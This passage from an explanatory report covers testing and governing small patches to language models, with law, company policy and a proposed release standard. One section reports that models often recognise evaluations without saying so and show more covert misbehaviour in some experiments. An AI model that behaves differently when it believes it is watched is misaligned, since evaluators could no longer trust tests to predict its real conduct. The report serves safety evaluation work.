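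Nearly all this evidence comes from fine-tuning. With a targeted patch, the engineer knows which weights or activations she changed, and she intends some of the downstream differences. A comparison on ordinary text can show effects she didn't expect, but she has to test the model's behaviour to learn whether they are regressions. A comparison that finds no unexpected effects doesn't prove the patch is safe, because every method missed known changes. Model diffing is therefore most useful for deciding which behavioural tests to write.

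### When a model recognises a test

One weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would have ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. Recognition also shows up in activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied.

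A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching a model's text for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases of this awareness.

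Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though it does not always do so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

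Kaplan found no sign that recognition of the questions as tests had affected his own results. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less change than the others. This is weak reassurance, because nearly all of his questions looked like tests, with two AI judges rating them about 6 out of 7 for resemblance.

If the original and patched models both behave a little better when tested, a paired comparison largely cancels out the improvement. It does not do so if the patch changes how readily the model recognises a test, or if the damage appears only when the model takes a conversation to be real. Replaying requests from real users, with their permission, makes the test harder to recognise. Comparing those results with results from standard tests can show whether the patch's measured effect differs between the two kinds of prompt.

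## What a safety-relevant edit should have to show before release

Tests can estimate how much damage a patch does, but somebody has to decide which tests a developer must run and how much damage is acceptable. Current laws and company policies mostly leave both decisions to the developer.

### What the law requires after a change

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of *catastrophic risk*, the risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,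 or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers choose their own criterion and publish it in a safety framework, so it is unclear whether a steering vector, which leaves every weight unchanged, modifies a model at all. The law also prescribes no tests, and a patch that made a model reject true statements would rarely matter to an assessment of catastrophic risk.

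New York will use the same trigger from 1 January 2027, when the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the original act did not require such a report and that the new requirement mirrors California's. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the act, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Writing a strict criterion for patches into the framework therefore carries more legal risk than writing a vague one. A similar dispute has already arisen in California, where a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident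 that it had complied.

In the European Union, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) describes this figure as a presumption within a broader, case-by-case test of whether the change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is "significant". It adds that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says the threshold does not apply to the original provider, whose later changes always count as part of the same model's lifecycle.

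Medical regulation offers a better template for patches. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the maker of an AI device to submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without applying again for each one, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains.

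With such a plan, the manufacturer commits to a validation method before seeing any results. The procedure suits changes the manufacturer can foresee, but a patch often responds to an unexpected problem. A language model developer could still plan for a type of patch, such as steering vectors applied at a specified layer and below a specified strength, and decide in advance which tests each patch of that type must pass.

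### What company frameworks require

Many developers have also published their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve. The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic show what can trigger new tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model the company plans to release externally. It lists incremental updates as covered only when they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that fine-tuned versions of a model below the framework's "High" capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

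OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, goes a little further. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. When it releases an updated model, it "may" run lighter evaluations.

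Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses the risks of a newly released model only if that model is significantly more capable than those already analysed. A separate rule covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic has also argued that developers should update a model's published safety documentation if they substantially modify the model.

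Most of these triggers detect gains in capability, but a hidden regression is usually a loss. A patch that weakens refusals adds no capability, although it can make existing capabilities easier to misuse. OpenAI counts refusals among its possible safeguards and promises to review them if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. After a small patch, that evidence would have to come from tests that the *Preparedness Framework* does not ordinarily require. Both companies may test more than their policies require.

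### Why computing power is a poor guide to small edits

A steering vector shows how far a patch can fall below the EU threshold. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. Suppose an engineer computes a vector by running 200 prompts of 500 tokens each through a model with a trillion parameters. This takes

2 × 10¹² × 200 × 500 = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

If the original training took 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, or roughly 170 million times as many.

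Edits that take this little compute can remove most of a model's refusals, as Glass and colleagues' edit did. A company that made such an edit to someone else's model would fall far below the threshold. Regulators could still decide that the change was significant, but only if somebody had measured it.

Counting the changed weights would not work either, since the size of an edit did not predict its damage in the medical networks.

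Computing power is more useful for deciding which models to regulate, because developers can estimate it before release and few small companies use enough to be covered. The California Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. That review is about which models the law covers, so it would not settle which edits need testing.

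### A graded standard

The standard below draws on evidence from program repair, model editing and steering. No regulator or developer has adopted it, and its numerical limits are a matter of judgement. It has three levels, and which one applies to a patch depends on how many people the patch could affect and whether the developer can withdraw it.

- In a *limited trial*, only informed testers use the patched model, and the developer can switch the patch off.
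- In a *general release*, the public uses the patched model, but the developer still runs it and can withdraw the patch.
- In a *permanent release*, the developer publishes the patched weights, or people use the model where one wrong answer could cause serious injury.

The table gives the nine requirements, a failure that supports each one, and the level at which it starts to apply.

| Requirement | Failure that supports it | Applies from |
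|---|---|---|
| Written statement of the fault class | Astra's instructions described weak mathematics, but its edit mostly stopped loops | Limited trial |
| Held-out target tests | An edit for JSON output worked on the practice wording but on none of 64 reworded prompts | Limited trial |
| Near and far controls | Changing Microsoft's founder damaged answers about its founding date, and steering towards JSON weakened refusals | Limited trial |
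| Tested way to undo the patch | A mask for reversing fact edits failed on 18% to 32% of new ones | Limited trial |
| Safety suite with a damage margin fixed in advance | Clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 41% | General release |
| Comparison with a simpler fix | Switching thinking off recovered 93% of Astra's gain on MATH-500 | General release |
| Re-testing with earlier patches in place | After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama3-8B did no better than guessing on the edited facts | General release |
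| Staged release | Two medical repairs broke nothing in 420,000 requests but broke a decision in 20 million | General release |
| Monitoring | Models can often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently | General release |

The written statement should list the inputs on which the model's behaviour should change and the similar inputs on which it should stay the same. Without the second list, an engineer can treat any side effect as part of the fix. The statement should also cover the settings where people will use the model, including its languages, its number format, and whether it reasons before answering. The medical repairs with very large weights worked in one number format and failed in another.

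Developers have to set the damage margin before they see the results, or they can choose one that the patch already meets. The margin should reflect how often each kind of request occurs. A small loss on ordinary requests can outweigh a large gain on rare ones, as happened when O'Brien and colleagues strengthened refusal.

Developers should rehearse the undo procedure to confirm that the original behaviour returns, even if they have kept the original weights. A hosted model may have to be restored on many machines, and removing the patch may change how later patches work if engineers tuned them with it in place.

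A permanent release would need all nine, with stricter margins and outsiders writing and running some of the tests. A general release of the same patch should come first, because the developer can't recall the weights once others have copied them.

### An invented example: steering against false claims

Suppose an assistant agrees with 300 of 1,000 false claims, and its developer builds a steering vector to reduce that number. In the written statement, the engineers commit to a model that disputes false factual claims, still accepts true claims and valid corrections, and otherwise answers as before. They set these limits in advance:

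- The patched model may accept at most 150 of 1,000 new false claims.
- On each control test, the 95% upper bound on the share of right responses that break must be below 2%.
- For refusals of harmful requests, that bound must be below 1%.

People who did not build the patch write the test items. They put each item to the original and patched models several times and count only changes that persist. The first version of the patch fails, so the engineers halve the steering strength and the testers write new items. For simplicity, we assume the original model scores the same on both sets. In every row but the first, the total is the number of items the original model handled correctly, and the figure in brackets is the upper bound.

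| Test | Limit | Full strength | Half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted, of 1,000 | 150 | 90 | 140 |
| True claims newly rejected, of 970 | 2% | 58 (7.4%) | 9 (1.6%) |
| Valid corrections no longer accepted, of 800 | 2% | 104 (15%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| Knowledge, mathematics and code answers newly wrong, of 1,500 | 2% | 14 (1.5%) | 12 (1.3%) |
| Harmful requests newly answered, of 960 | 1% | 6 (1.2%) | 3 (0.8%) |
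| Harmless requests newly refused, of 900 | 2% | 10 (1.9%) | 9 (1.7%) |

The full-strength patch is better at its main task but fails both near controls by a wide margin. It also narrowly fails on harmful requests. It broke only 0.6% of those refusals, but 960 items are too few to rule out a rate of 1%. A larger test could reverse the result on harmful requests, but not the failures on the near controls.

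The half-strength patch meets every limit. We can check whether the limits are sensible by assuming that users make nine true claims for every false one. Over 10,000 claims, the half-strength patch would make the model accept 160 fewer false claims and reject about 81 more true ones. The full-strength patch would make it accept 210 fewer false claims but reject about 522 more true ones, adding about 2.5 times as many errors as it removed.

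Next, the developer tries a simpler fix, instructing the model to check each claim before agreeing. With the instruction alone, the model still accepts 210 of the 1,000 false claims, so there is a reason to use the patch. If the instruction had cut that number to 145 without exceeding any damage limit, the patch should have failed this requirement despite its good scores.

Two further results limit when the developer can use the patch. In Korean, the patched model newly rejects 48 of 960 true claims (5%), so the developer leaves the patch off in Korean and in any untested language. The assistant also has an older steering vector for JSON output. With both vectors on, the model newly answers 31 harmful requests instead of 3, so the new patch has to stay off whenever the older vector is on.

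The developer then turns the patch on for 1% of English conversations, which is 10,000 a day if the assistant handles a million. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once within three days, but it could still go unnoticed. Reviewers therefore read random samples of conversations with both the patched and original models, which helps them separate the effects of the patch from ordinary variation. The developer has already decided to switch the patch off if the reviewers find true claims newly rejected at a rate above 2%.

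These results would support a general release in English with JSON output off. They would not support publishing the patched weights, because the developer could not stop other people from using the model in Korean or steering it towards JSON.

### Objections to strict validation

The known fault continues while a patch is being tested. If the assistant in the example receives 10,000 false claims a day, each day of delay allows about 1,600 false agreements that the half-strength patch would have prevented. A developer can shorten the delay by preparing the far controls and the safety suite before any fault appears, since neither depends on the particular patch. For an urgent fault, such as a model giving dangerous instructions, accepting more damage from the patch for a short time makes sense. The developer could release the patch after the core tests and have it switch off automatically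 after two weeks unless it has passed the rest. Without an expiry date, developers would probably come to use the emergency route for most patches.

Full retraining causes regressions too, which is a good reason to hold retrained models to the same damage limits as patched ones. In Tokui and colleagues' test on cats and dogs, retraining caused errors on more images the model had previously classified correctly than either patching tool did. Llama 3.1 did reliably worse than Llama 3 on about a tenth of Cacioli's questions. If only patches faced the limits, developers would have an incentive to retrain even where a patch would do less harm. At present they may instead have an incentive to patch, since a new frontier model triggers a risk assessment and a small patch usually doesn't.

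Small developers may be unable to afford large test suites. The labor often costs more than running the tests, since writing good near controls and judging the answers could take weeks of skilled work. If the example's tests contain 7,000 items, running them five times on each of two models at 500 tokens per answer would take 35 million tokens and cost $70 at an assumed price of $2 per million. Developers could share far controls and safety tests, and a limited trial needs fewer items. But a patch to a hospital's model can do serious harm even if a small company made it, so the requirements should depend on the use and not on the developer's revenue. A small developer that cannot meet them could keep the patch in a limited trial.

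Developers can also tailor their edits to published tests. In Faro and colleagues' benchmark, some AI models' repairs rarely held up beyond the examples available to the models. The standard's test types and damage limits can be public while outside testers keep the test items private. Testers should also limit the number of attempts, because each pass or fail result gives the developer some information about the hidden items. Other people can't check whether private items are fair, but they could do so later if the testers published each set after replacing it.

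### Where a proof could replace tests

A proof that an edit is local can make some control tests unnecessary. In the robot controller, the edited rows could not affect instructions that contained none of the edited words. Language model developers could get a similar guarantee by making a patch conditional.

Suppose a classifier turns on the steering vector only in conversations where a user asserts a factual claim, which are 3% of the total. In the other 97%, the model performs the same computation as before, so the patch cannot break any answer. The developer no longer needs far controls for those conversations, but it still has to measure how often the classifier turns the patch on and repeat the control tests on the conversations where it does.

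The locality guarantee has to apply to the system people use. It does not hold for edits to Gemma's embedding table, and AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only a sample of keys, so both still need control tests. Target tests also remain necessary, because a proof of locality cannot show that a patch corrects the fault.

The developer in the example would also still need to run safety tests. An attacker could turn the patch on by including a factual claim in a harmful request, so the developer would have to add such claims to its harmful test requests and check that the patched model still refused them.
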